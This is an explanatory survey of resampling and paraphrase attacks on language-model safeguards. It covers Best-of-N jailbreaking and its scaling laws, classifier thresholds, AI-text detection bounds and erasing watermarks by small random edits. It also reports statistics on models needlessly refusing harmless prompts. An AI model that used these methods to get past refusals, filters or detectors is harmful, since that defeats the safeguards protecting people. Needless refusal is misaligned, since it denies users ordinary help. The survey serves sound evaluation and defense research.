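# Cheap resampling and paraphrase attacks on language-model safeguards

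## What the safeguards are and why another attempt costs little

Safeguards on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are measures that stop a model from giving harmful output or that identify its output as AI-made. In a resampling attack, someone repeats a request that the model has declined until it answers. A paraphrase attack changes the wording between tries but keeps the meaning. Many safeguards hold against most single tries, but another try costs almost nothing, and a program can make thousands overnight.

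People use this method in several settings. An attacker can repeat a harmful request until a model that usually refuses it gives an answer. A student can run AI-written text through a paraphraser (a program, usually another language model, that rewrites text and keeps its meaning) until the text passes as human-written. An automated search can try thousands of prompts to find one that gets past the filters around a commercial model. Researchers call an input a jailbreak if it gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should stop.

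### Four safeguards

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers usually take a finished model and train it further on harmful queries paired with refusals, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes. A refusal is therefore text the model writes, not a decision by a separate component. When the training fails, the model may give a person instructions they should not have, or it may turn away a harmless question. The second failure occurs because the training examples also contain innocent words, and the model learns to refuse in response to those too.

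In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 models that anyone can download, most of them from 2024 or earlier, refused harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. On one benchmark, Meta's Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts, including a request for help with a website about free speech, and answered 0.30% of the toxic ones unsafely. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless prompts but answered 29.71% of the toxic ones unsafely. Across the 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated. The Indian model Airavata-7B, for example, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still answered 11.70% of the toxic ones unsafely. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training small models to refuse and warned against treating current methods as a solved, reliable defense.

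Input and output classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers, respectively, and can block them. Each produces a score, and the company sets the threshold above which the system blocks. A miss matters most where the possible harm is largest, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, aimed its classifiers at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A false alarm denies an ordinary user an answer. The first published version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that its successor flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run. On a service with a million conversations a day, blocked conversations would fall from about 3,800 to about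 500. The newer system runs a check that needs little computing on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a check that needs more. It also reads each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own.

An AI-text detector estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. Universities use detectors on essays, and editors use them on submissions. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026) complains that nobody can check the resulting number. Goldbach spent a decade building plagiarism software, which let an accuser produce the copied source. A detector provides no source, yet a student can be accused on its score alone. The same article repeats a finding that seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. That test dates from 2023, so it is better evidence of whom false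 alarms harm than of how often detectors err in 2026. Johnston reported in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that professional writers fear for their reputations and their work. Failing to detect AI text also does harm, because a grade may then certify a skill the student lacks. Goldbach cites research from England's higher-education regulator, which found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own.

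Watermarking requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model. As the model writes, the software shifts its word choices into a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but a secret key can reveal. The test is therefore narrower than a detector's, because it checks only for one provider's pattern. The provider can estimate in advance how often human writing will match by chance and set the threshold accordingly. A false match still labels a person's writing as AI-generated, and readers would probably trust it more than a detector's score. A missed watermark lets AI text pass as human, which does more harm if readers take the lack of a watermark as proof that a person wrote the text.

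### Many wordings, and many answers to each

Classifiers, detectors and refusal training all learn from examples, and those examples cover only a tiny fraction of the ways to say the same thing. Each choice of wording multiplies the total, so a sentence with ten places where the writer could choose among five equivalent expressions has 5^10, or nearly ten million, wordings.

*HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012) estimates how many ways a sentence can be worded. Annotators wrote alternative English translations for the phrases in 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences averaging 24 words, and software combined these into whole sentences. With all the annotators' alternatives pooled, the median sentence in each language had more than 20 billion versions. Some of these were bad English, but the count also left out some valid translations. An independent human translation differed from the nearest listed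 version by an average of 19% for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. A request of several sentences has far more versions, because the counts for each sentence multiply. Attackers can also use augmentations, which are random changes to the surface of a request that leave its meaning readable, to produce variants that no translator would write.

An attacker doesn't even have to change the words of a prompt to get a different answer. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and draws one at random. If 98% of the draws begin a refusal, the other 2% begin something else, and the model continues from there. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which should produce the same answer every time, but in practice it doesn't.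 The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced this to server load. The number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors and occasionally makes a different token the most likely one.

Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models respond consistently when they receive the same harmful prompt repeatedly. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each at various temperatures, and had another model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full one. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts drew different labels on different tries. Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% did. These figures somewhat overstate the risk, because they count switches from refusal to partial answer, some of the variation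 came from the labelling, and the least stable prompts were requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether an answer does harm. Most prompts drew the same label all 20 times, but a single refusal doesn't show that a model will refuse the same prompt every time.

### Counting attempts

An attempt is one query and the model's response to it. The attack success rate at N (ASR@N) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers at least once within N attempts.

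Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests. The model answers 2 of them on the first try, so the attack success rate for one try (ASR@1) is 2%. The tester then makes 100 tries at each request against the same model and safeguards, and the model answers 40 of the requests at least once, so ASR@100 is 40%. ASR@100 measures the share of requests answered at least once, not the share of tries that work, so as few as 40 harmful answers in 10,000 tries would produce this figure. The Best-of-N attack exploits the difference between the two rates by making N varied attempts at a request and keeping any that succeed.

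The judge that decides which responses count as harmful can be a person, but with thousands of responses to read, it is usually another model. Its mistakes matter more as N grows. If a judge wrongly called 1 harmless response in 100 harmful, and its errors were independent, then over 100 attempts it would record a success on about 63% of the requests that the model never answered. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) therefore checked by hand every response that their judge had flagged. They also counted a response as harmful if it gave any relevant information, however incomplete, and a stricter standard would have lowered their rates. Al Hasan and Biswas ran two judges over the same responses and found that they agreed well on needless refusals but much less well on harmful answers, whose rate is the figure people usually quote.

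Most of these attacks are black-box, meaning that the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, as any customer can. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs, such as human-written texts, that a safeguard wrongly flags. An attack success rate means little without the false positive rate, since a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero.

### Who pays for another attempt

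The attacker pays per query, needs only one success, and discards the failures. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of a best-of-N run with N = 100 against OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o at $9.

The defender has to stop every attempt but cannot simply tighten the filter, because a stricter filter would also block more requests from innocent users, who far outnumber attackers. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers first set limits on false positives (for example, at most half a percentage point more than an unguarded system on one collection of real multi-turn chats), then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Jailbreaks that score below the thresholds get through, and persistent attackers search for them.

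Defenders can partly control how many attempts an attacker needs, even if each one is cheap. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated how much an attacker with its automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $24 for xAI's Grok 4.5 on cyberattacks. The search found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimate was more than $14,000.

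Repeated attempts are also easy to notice because they run through the provider's own servers, and the provider has good reason to close an account that sends thousands of refused requests. The answers that get through may also be poor. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises of the kind that had slipped past older classifiers, and Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Someone who paraphrases an essay faces less of both problems, because they can rewrite in private, check each draft against a public detector and hand in only the last one.

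Antivirus companies faced a similar problem in the early 1990s. Their scanners searched files for signatures, sequences of bytes unique to one known virus. Virus writers responded with polymorphic viruses, which encrypt themselves and generate a new decryption routine for each infection, so no two copies look alike. At first, researchers wrote a detection program for each such virus by hand. Symantec, in *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996), estimated that this took days or months per virus, while the virus writers' engines could generate billions of variations automatically. Some scanners did not survive those years, according to a later Symantec paper, *Hunting for Metamorphic*. A fix aimed at the whole class of viruses helped. Every copy had to decrypt the same body before it could do anything, so, as Nachenberg explained in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (1997),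 scanners began to run suspect files inside a simulated computer and wait for that body to appear. An update for a new virus then took minutes or hours, although a few viruses already resisted the technique. Defenders of language models have a somewhat harder problem, because reworded requests share a meaning but no identical hidden text, and a paraphrased essay may contain nothing that a human author could not have written.

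### Two questions and the evidence on them

How much does repetition help an attacker, and how effective is a patch against it? A patch is a change that a developer makes to a safeguard in response to a known failure. The virus history suggests that a patch's effectiveness depends on whether it covers one wording or something that all the wordings share.

Theory can address the first question for any number of attempts, including numbers too large to test, and can prove that some filters and detectors must fail. A proof covers only the attacker and safeguard it assumes, which may not resemble any product on sale. Laboratory experiments use real attempts against real models and can hold everything fixed except the wording. Their weaknesses are the judge, the short list of test requests, and the age of the results. Those on models from before 2025 are out of date and need checking against later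 work.

Tests of deployed models examine the system customers use, with its classifiers running. The results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test, and a search that finds no successful attack shows only that this particular method failed within its budget. FAR.AI includes that warning with its own results. Records from real use, such as companies' accounts of the users they have banned, show what attackers do in practice but omit those the companies didn't detect. The most direct evidence on patches comes from trials in which researchers fix a known failure, attack again with new wordings, and measure how much of the improvement remains.

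## Theory: how success grows with the number of attempts

Take one harmful request, and suppose that every attempt at it has the same probability p of getting a harmful answer, whatever happened on earlier attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability

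1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a probability p of 0.001 of producing a harmful answer, someone who tries the request once will almost certainly see a refusal. The chance of at least one harmful answer rises to about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−pN) when p is small, so the chance of success depends only on p times N. If a safeguard divides p by ten, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is weak protection if attempts are nearly free.

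ASR@N is an average over a list of requests, and putting the average p into this formula gives the wrong answer. In the earlier example, ASR@1 was 2% and ASR@100 was 40%. If every request had a p of 2%, ASR@100 would be about 87%. The lower figure of 40% means that p varies between requests. A few requests break easily and account for most of the 2% average, while many have a p far below 2%.

### Hard requests and the power law

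*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports a puzzle in the best-of-N data of Hughes and colleagues. The data covered 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and models from 2024 or earlier, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. For each individual request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with N, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the requests, that chance shrank much more slowly and followed a power law, in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another.

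The power law is −log(ASR@N) ≈ a·N^(−b), where a and b are constants for a given model and type of attack. Once most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR@N) nearly equals 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts this share by the same fraction, whereas under exponential decay each additional attempt would do so. The power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Small language models showed the same pattern when they repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems, so the cause is not specific to refusals.

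This happens because p varies enormously between requests. Suppose half of all requests have a p of 0.1, a quarter have 0.01, an eighth have 0.001, and so on. After 10 attempts at every request, 65% are unbroken. After 100 attempts 33% are, after 1,000 about 16%, and after 10,000 about 8%. Every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share, which is a power law with b of about 0.3, even though the unbroken share of each group falls exponentially. After N attempts, almost all requests with p well above 1/N have broken and almost none of those with p well below 1/N have, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N.

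Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the density of p, meaning how concentrated the requests are around each value of p. If the density near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), then for large N the average follows a power law with exponent b. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies a density of this form. If b is 1, the density is flat near zero, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many requests unbroken. If b is below 1, requests are concentrated near zero and the attacker's progress is slower. Only the hardest requests affect b. A test with one attempt per request gives almost no information about b, because it measures the average p, which depends mostly on the easy requests.

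Meta's Llama 3 8B was the exception in the data. The share of requests on which it remained unbroken fell faster than any power law. Hughes and colleagues had broken it on all 159 requests within their budget of attempts, so its distribution had no heavy tail of very hard requests, those with p near zero, to slow the fall in the average.

It is less clear why the success rates of real requests should have the right density near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build test sets deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report a neat power law than a messy curve. If so, the exponent depends partly on the test set and would differ for an attacker with a different list of requests.

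### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

Testing 10,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so a developer would like to predict the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). The average p is α/(α+β). Near zero the second factor is almost 1, so α plays the part of b in the theorem. For large N this gives

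ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The ratio in brackets is a constant that sets the level of the curve, and α sets how fast the unbroken share falls.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the constant is 1.69. The formula then gives an ASR of 73% at 100 attempts, 89% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000. At one attempt it gives a negative number, but the exact version, which has Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) in place of N^(−α), gives the average p, about 9%. If every request had that average p, 100 attempts each would break 99.99% of them. Because p varies between requests, each tenfold increase in N only cuts the unbroken share to 40% of its previous value, from 27% to 11% to 4%. Reaching an ASR of 99% would take about 370,000 attempts per request.

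To test the forecasts, Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests, using three attack methods against two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with two judges. They then used their method to forecast ASR@1,000 from only 100 of the attempts per request. Across the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler baseline.

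The baseline substitutes the success rate observed on each request for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N. Its weakness is how it handles requests with no observed successes. A request with a p of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of yielding no successes in 100 attempts, and the baseline would then set p to zero and predict that no attempt will ever succeed. The Beta method instead estimates how many of the requests with no observed successes have a small p and how small it is likely to be. In one case, where the attack made random changes to the text of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, the baseline predicted an ASR@1,000 of 77.2% and the Beta method predicted 89.4%. The true value was 92.6%.

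These results are good, with some reservations. The Beta curve passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues put the other three down partly to an excess of requests that almost never or almost always succeed, though the forecasts were still close. The errors that remained were more often too low than too high, which is the dangerous direction for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release. And α and β belong to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. Changing only the judge, for random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B, moved the fitted α from 0.81 to 0.54. (The paper also remarks that a small α means fast growth in risk. Its own formula implies the opposite.)

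Because α differs between attacks, some gain more than others from repeated attempts, and the attack that works better at one attempt may work worse at a hundred. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted curves imply that a model trained to write additions to harmful requests succeeded on about 27% of first attempts, compared with 15% for random text changes. The random changes overtook the trained model at 15 attempts, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with its 75%. A developer who ranked the two attacks by first-attempt success would therefore have the order wrong for attackers who can automate many attempts.

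A safeguard that stops more individual attempts can likewise lose its advantage when attempts are repeated. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests to Google's Gemma-2-9B under two defenses. Telling the model to assess each request before answering stopped 99.8% of attempts, while a separate input classifier stopped 95.6%. At least one attempt succeeded on 12 requests under self-assessment and on 10 under the classifier. The classifier missed about 440 of the 10,000 attempts, but nearly all of these must have been repeated successes on the same few requests. Self-assessment missed only about 20 attempts, but these were spread over 12 requests, so its roughly twentyfold lower miss rate did not protect more requests against 100 attempts each.

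### Does the power law last?

All of this assumes that the line stays straight beyond the measured range. Two groups of results from 2026 suggest that it bends, but their explanations conflict.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the type of attack changes the shape of the curve. When they sampled a model repeatedly with the plain request, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts fell as a power law. When they added text that a program had optimized to defeat refusals, the share fell as a power law at first and then exponentially. In their theorem, the difference depends on the requests with the lowest p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, the power law continues because some requests remain hard to break however large N becomes. If the attack is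 strong enough to give every request at least some minimum p, the unbroken share gains an extra factor of (1 − p_min)^N, which eventually makes the decline exponential.

Suppose that, in the Beta example, every attempt on every request had an additional, independent 0.1% chance of success. After 100 attempts, the difference would be small. After 1,000, the share of requests still unbroken would be 4% instead of 11%, and after 10,000 it would be about one in 500,000 instead of one in 24. A forecast based on the first 100 attempts would miss nearly all of this effect.

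*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* covers models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), two ways of optimizing the added text, and requests from HarmBench and a similar collection, AdvBench. The effect depended on the strength of both the model and the attack. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B bent sharply, while the curve for a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed almost straight.

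Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that there was never a fixed power law, and that the exponential ending may come from testing too few requests. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. The tail of a bell curve thins out faster than any power law, so there are fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution implies, and the exponent rises slowly as N grows.

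The data come from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and between 100 and 400 AdvBench requests, with up to 10,000 attempts per request on two of the models. Most of the tests added random noise to a model's internal representation of the request, which requires access to the model itself. A smaller test that changed the text instead gave curves of the same form. On Qwen2.5-7B, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter judge, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65. No single request accounted for more than half of the unbroken share in that range, so one hard-to-break request cannot explain the rise.

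Biroli also fitted the competing curves to 100 attempts and compared their forecasts up to 10,000. The bell-curve forecasts of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for each of the two language models, while those from the Beta method of Feng and colleagues were off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. On one model, the two methods did equally well up to about 300 attempts. The Beta method's drift shows only over a wide range of N, so its good results at 1,000 attempts don't contradict Biroli's finding.

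Any finite test set has a hardest request. Once an attacker has made enough attempts to break all the others, the unbroken share depends on that one request, and the chance that a single request remains unbroken always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from the same data. Each subset followed the common curve at first and then departed from it, with larger subsets departing later. An infinite set of requests would never depart from the curve.

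Llama 3 8B fits this account too. Its safeguards had failed on all 159 requests during testing, so no unbroken requests remained. A longer list might have included requests hard enough to restore something like a power law.

The same argument may explain the crossover that Halder and colleagues found, since it predicts much of what they saw. A stronger attack raises p on every request, so the attacker reaches the end of the list sooner, and the exponential part of the curve falls within the number of attempts the researchers could make. The same would happen with a weaker model. A strong model's curve would stay straight only because the attacker had not yet reached the hardest requests. But Biroli did not test optimized attacks and says that the bell-curve model does not describe them, so optimized text may still give every request a minimum p.

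A judge's false alarms could also create a false minimum, and the measured curve would then end exponentially even if the model never gave harmful answers to some requests. Biroli found this in the data on Qwen2.5-3B. On the 20 hardest requests, a person checked 97 answers that only the more lenient of two judges had flagged, and just 2 were harmful. A constant rate of judge error should affect both conditions in the other study, so it would not explain why the crossover appeared only with added text. However, optimized text may confuse a judge more often.

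Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same optimized attack on one model with lists of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 requests, and having people check the successes on the hardest ones. If the crossover moves to larger N as the list grows, it is an effect of the list, but if it stays in place, the attack has a real minimum p. Nobody has published such a test. On present evidence, Biroli's explanation looks somewhat more likely for random changes to a request, while the question is open for optimized attacks.

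*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, to success against the attacker's computing resources. Attacks differ in how much computing an attempt takes, so this fit doesn't help to choose between the other proposals.

Whether the bend comes from a rising exponent or a switch to exponential growth, a developer who extends a straight line through the first 100 attempts will underestimate how many requests break by the 10,000th attempt.

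### Where the assumptions fail

The basic formula requires each attempt to be an independent draw. Zhang and colleagues discovered in their own experiment that this requirement can fail unnoticed. They had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so their 100 recorded attempts were close to one attempt copied 100 times. They repeated all their tests at a higher temperature, and they recommend counting the distinct responses to each request.

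Partial dependence between attempts also affects the chance of success. If half of all wordings of a request work 2% of the time and the other half never work, an attempt with a random wording has a 1% chance of success on average. Choosing a new random wording each time gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Choosing one wording at random and sending it 100 times gives only a 43% chance, because half the time the chosen wording can't work.

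Defenders can make exact repetition useless by screening requests with a separate classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text. A model that assesses requests as part of writing its answer, by contrast, makes a new, random safety decision every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers to separate screening from answering, but they did not measure how much this would increase delay, computing or refusals of innocent requests. Separate screening also does little against rewording. In one of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier failed on 13 of 100 requests when the prompt stayed the same and on 57 when it varied.

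The formula also keeps p fixed, but p can change between attempts. It can rise if the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt, and then the curve for blind repetition understates the danger. It can fall if the developer patches the model partway through. In either case, the chance that every attempt fails is still a product, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) and so on, but nobody can forecast it from the first 100 attempts without knowing how both sides will respond.

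The least realistic assumption is that the judge is perfect, and Biroli's audit shows roughly how large the errors can be. Two automated judges scored the same answers from Qwen2.5-3B, and the first flagged 4.4% as unsafe while the second flagged 0.3%. After hand-labelling 500 answers, Biroli estimated that only 14% of the first judge's flags were correct, against 79% of the second's. But of the harmful answers that at least one judge had flagged, the first caught 85% and the second only 30%. An estimate of ASR@10,000 can therefore be too high or too low. Attackers have a similar problem, because one good answer among thousands is of little use to someone who can't recognize it.

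In the theory, an attacker can keep trying indefinitely, but in practice a provider can limit attempts or close accounts. A limit cuts the curve off at some N and leaves the earlier part unchanged, so it helps less when the curve rises steeply at the start. In the Beta example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, an attacker strictly limited to 10 attempts per request would still succeed on 41% of the requests on the list.

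### Lowering the curve or changing its slope

On logarithmic axes, the unbroken share in the Beta formula is a straight line against N. A safeguard can raise this share by lowering every request's p by the same factor, which shifts the line without changing its slope, or by giving more requests a p very close to zero, which makes the line flatter.

The table starts from the same example and applies each kind of improvement. The figures are the share of requests broken.

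| Safeguard | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (α = 0.4, β = 4) | 9% | 89% | 96% |
| Every p divided by ten | 0.9% | 73% | 89% |
| α lowered to 0.1 | 2.4% | 43% | 55% |

Dividing every p by ten looks better than lowering α in an ordinary safety test, where it reduces the success rate from 9% to 0.9%. But an attacker can cancel it by making ten times as many attempts, so the 89% in its last column is the same as the original model's success rate after 1,000 attempts. Lowering α to 0.1 protects less on the first attempt but more after about 30. Each tenfold increase in attempts then leaves 79% of the unbroken requests unbroken, compared with 40% at the original α.

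If a patch blocks half of the wordings that work for each request, without affecting the rest, it halves p, and by the formula ASR@1,000 falls from 89% to 86%. Blocking nine-tenths would reduce it only to 73%. To lower it further, a patch has to reduce p by a much larger factor on at least some requests, which means covering nearly all the wordings of those requests at once.

Biroli reaches a similar conclusion from the bell-curve model. For the same average difficulty, a wider spread between requests makes a model weaker against a few attempts and stronger against very many. Some requests stay easy to break, and whether that is acceptable depends on which ones they are. The curve can't show this because it counts every request equally. A model that is extremely hard to break on nerve-agent instructions but fairly easy to break on insults would have the same curve as a model with the reverse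 pattern, although the first is preferable.

A safeguard that stops some requests completely would cap ASR@N as well as flatten the line. Feng and colleagues extend their formula to this case. If a fraction π of requests have a p of exactly zero, ASR@N can never rise above 1 − π, however many attempts the attacker makes. Testing cannot confirm that a request has a p of zero, because even 10,000 failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a p of up to about 0.0003. In Biroli's longest run on Qwen2.5-7B, 43 of the 400 requests never produced an answer that both judges rated harmful. Some of these requests may be unbreakable, and others may succeed with another 10,000 attempts.

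## Theory: proofs that detection and filtering have limits

Although testing can't confirm that a safeguard is unbreakable, a proof can sometimes show that some attack must succeed. Since 2023, researchers have published such proofs about AI-text detectors, watermarks, refusal training and classifiers. Researchers disagree about whether real text and real attackers satisfy the proofs' assumptions, though hardly anyone disputes the mathematics.

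### Detectors and the overlap between human and AI text

A detector of AI-written text scores each text and flags those above a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector does across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

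Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that no detector can have an AUROC above

1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. To calculate TV, one would list every possible text, take the difference between the probability that a person writes it and the probability that the model does, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the total. TV is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

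For any set of texts a detector flags, the probability that an AI text falls in the set exceeds the probability that a human text does by at most TV. The share of AI texts caught is therefore at most the false positive rate plus TV, and never more than 1. Averaging this upper bound over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula.

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. A university that accepted a false positive rate of 1% could catch at most 21% of AI essays, and catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows that with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the best detector misjudges a share (1 − TV)/2 of them, which is 40% when TV is 0.2. A better algorithm can approach this limit but can't pass it, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

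Sadasivan and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people. In one of their experiments, larger networks learned an artificial language more exactly. In another, they sorted the tokens of real text into five groups and compared sequences of groups, and larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, came closer to human text. But grouping tokens can't increase TV, so these estimates are only lower limits, which can fall even if the real TV doesn't. Developers also train chatbots to answer in a particular manner, which may keep TV high. An attacker can reduce it by paraphrasing, as Sadasivan and colleagues did, or by training a model to imitate particular people. The bound does little to limit the detection of watermarked text, because the watermark itself can push TV close to 1.

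### When more text helps

The bound applies to detection from a single text. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied that a detector often has several texts from the same source. If n such texts are independent, the bound depends on the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI collections of n texts. This distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless the human and AI distributions are identical. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving TV quadruples the number needed.

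Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a model's posts and 40% of people's, and the posts differ in no other way. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.2 per post. A detector that counts the phrase has an AUROC of 0.60 on one post, about 0.93 on 25 posts and 0.998 on 100. If the shares were 55% and 45%, the detector would need about 100 posts to reach 0.93.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on text from models released in 2023 or earlier. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs. If the scores are normally distributed, a second independent passage should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so some of the improvement may have come from how they built the pairs. Paraphrasing reduced detection performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect.

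The two results are compatible. The second applies to a platform that suspects an account with hundreds of posts, while the first applies to a teacher with one essay. A longer essay helps the teacher somewhat, but its sentences share a subject and a style, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred separate posts. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem, which covers dependent samples, requires more text. Schnell points out that extra text never makes the best possible detector worse, but without further assumptions it may not reduce the error to zero. The calculation also assumes that one source wrote everything, which is false when a student edits AI paragraphs into their own essay.

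Schnell's more serious objection, which applies to both sides, is that there is no single distribution of human writing. A child in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language choose words differently, and models vary with their version and instructions. A detector can therefore separate one group of writers from one model almost perfectly and still fail with other writers or another model. Schnell cites Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for the essays in one graduate admissions exam and reported near-perfect results. Such results are much less informative about other essays than about that exam.

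An attacker can also make AI text harder to detect by deliberately reducing TV. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, modelled an attacker who uses samples of human writing to guide repeated rewriting of an AI text, one sentence at a time. They proved that the distance from human text is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks exponentially with the number of rewrites, and the second shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of human samples. In the simplest case, where sentences don't affect each other, the first term is at most n·e^(−τk/n) for a text of n sentences after k attempted rewrites, where τ is the chance that a rewrite is accepted. With 20 sentences and half the rewrites accepted, 240 attempts bring this term just below 0.05.

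Ponde and colleagues assume a fixed list of acceptable phrasings for each sentence, any combination of which preserves quality and meaning. They also assume that one number describes how people choose among the phrasings, whatever the subject. This last assumption is doubtful. If people's habits don't fit it, the rewriting converges on an imperfect imitation, and enough samples would reveal the difference. (The paper also has a version that drops this assumption and learns a rewriting rule from the samples.)

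### Erasing a watermark by small steps

A watermark can escape the detection bound, so its limits need a separate proof. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks, which survive a specified set of changes, from strong ones, which no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without badly damaging the text. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

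The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed text is as good an answer to the prompt as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have some fixed chance of preserving quality. It also requires that enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other. The changes may alter the meaning. For example, a student who wants the same grade can use an essay that makes a different argument.

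The attack on a watermark is a random walk. The attacker changes a few words, keeps the new version if it is at least as good as the original, and otherwise tries again from the previous version. After enough steps, the text is close to a random draw from all the good answers and has almost no statistical connection to the original. It therefore has almost no connection to the secret key, so the watermark test flags it about as often as it flags human writing. Making the watermark more elaborate doesn't help, and the attacker doesn't need to know which scheme the provider uses.

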